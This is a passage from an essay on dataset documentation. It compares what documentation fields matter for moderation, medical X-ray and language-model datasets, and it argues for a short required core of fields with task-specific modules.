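| Origin of the labels | Relabel if annotators judged features instead of violations, or didn't see the thread | Prefer radiologists' readings to labels that software took from reports | Not needed for raw text, but needed for people's ratings of answers |
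| Annotators | Reweight separate votes when comments attack a group | Check expertise and the number of readers per image | Check whose preferences shaped the answers |
| Models used | Recheck labels that a model drafted | Check the errors of any software that read the reports | Avoid a base model related to the one that wrote the data |

The same heading can thus call for very different information. "Source" means a website in one column and a scanner in another. Some fields can be omitted. Developers training a pneumonia detector don't need to know the radiologists' religion, and a corpus of raw web pages may have no annotators.

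The filtering entry for the moderator comes from a real case that Onuoha and colleagues describe. Other people reused a collection of posts labelled for sentiment as safety data, although its makers had deleted offensive content while collecting it. A model trained on such data would have few examples of the content it is supposed to detect.

For X-rays, Rostamzadeh and colleagues suggest asking whether the makers recorded healthy patients on one device and diseased patients on another. If they did, a model could learn the hospital shortcut by recognizing the device instead of the disease. A maker can answer this question quickly. An observed failure also supports asking for the patient fields. Alderman and colleagues cite classifiers, trained on large public X-ray collections, that missed disease more often in underserved groups.

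The column for the language model is the least certain, because such a model has no single use and no single consequence of failure. The nearest case in Weigel and colleagues' study is AqQua, a project to train a general model on several billion images of plankton from more than 40 laboratories. The team considered it essential to flag duplicates and corrupt values and to know where, when and at what scale each image was taken. The team was willing to lose records of how the laboratories had processed their images, because combining thousands of datasets would otherwise have been impractical.

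A language model developer faces a similar trade-off, but AqQua's ratings reflect what the team needed for training. A biologist who later uses the model to compare two lakes might need the discarded processing records. Someone who adapts a general model for a particular job should therefore make a new list of the fields that job needs, and may find that the original developer discarded some of that information.

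### A short core or one long form?

Using a single long form for every dataset has some advantages. Makers don't have to predict how people will use their data, users can compare datasets question by question, and makers record facts while someone still remembers them. Rostamzadeh and colleagues tried to fill in their own form for three public health datasets that they hadn't made. They found it especially hard to find out how the makers had acquired the data, could only infer the makers' motives, and had to search websites, code repositories, papers and news articles for other answers.

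But even a short compulsory question takes a lot of time in total. If the makers of 500,000 datasets, roughly the number on Hugging Face, each spent five minutes on one question, they would spend about 42,000 hours on it, or some 20 years of full-time work. The question would still save as much time as it took if it spared a user one day's work on about one dataset in a hundred. A question about dates might well meet that threshold. One about the calibration of medical devices would easily meet it for X-ray datasets, but not for most others.

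Small teams would feel the burden most. Alderman and colleagues point out that individual researchers may struggle to find the time, and want funders to pay for documentation. A long form could also favour large companies, or lead people to fill the boxes with uninformative phrases.

A short set of required fields, with extra fields for particular uses, avoids much of this. NeurIPS already has such a set, and the ratings in earth science suggest that different projects share some basic needs. Weigel and colleagues also raise the idea of separate modules for particular tasks, with targets as the first example. A few questions could determine which modules apply, such as whether the data describes people, whether anyone labelled it and whether a model generated any of it. Someone documenting weather records would then not have to answer questions about annotators.

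A field outside the core may turn out to matter for a use that nobody foresaw. Makers can reduce this risk by saving material they already have, including the annotators' instructions, the code with its settings and the addresses of the sources. Saving a file takes far less time than answering twenty questions about it, and a later user with an unusual need can search the file for the answer. The core should therefore favour facts that many users would act on, that take little time to record and that nobody could recover afterwards.

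The core with additions seems the better choice, provided somebody maintains the additions. A dataset's original makers can't be expected to document every set of labels that other people add to it. Rostamzadeh and colleagues propose that the research community add information about widely used new versions, and that the dataset's owners or maintainers confirm it.
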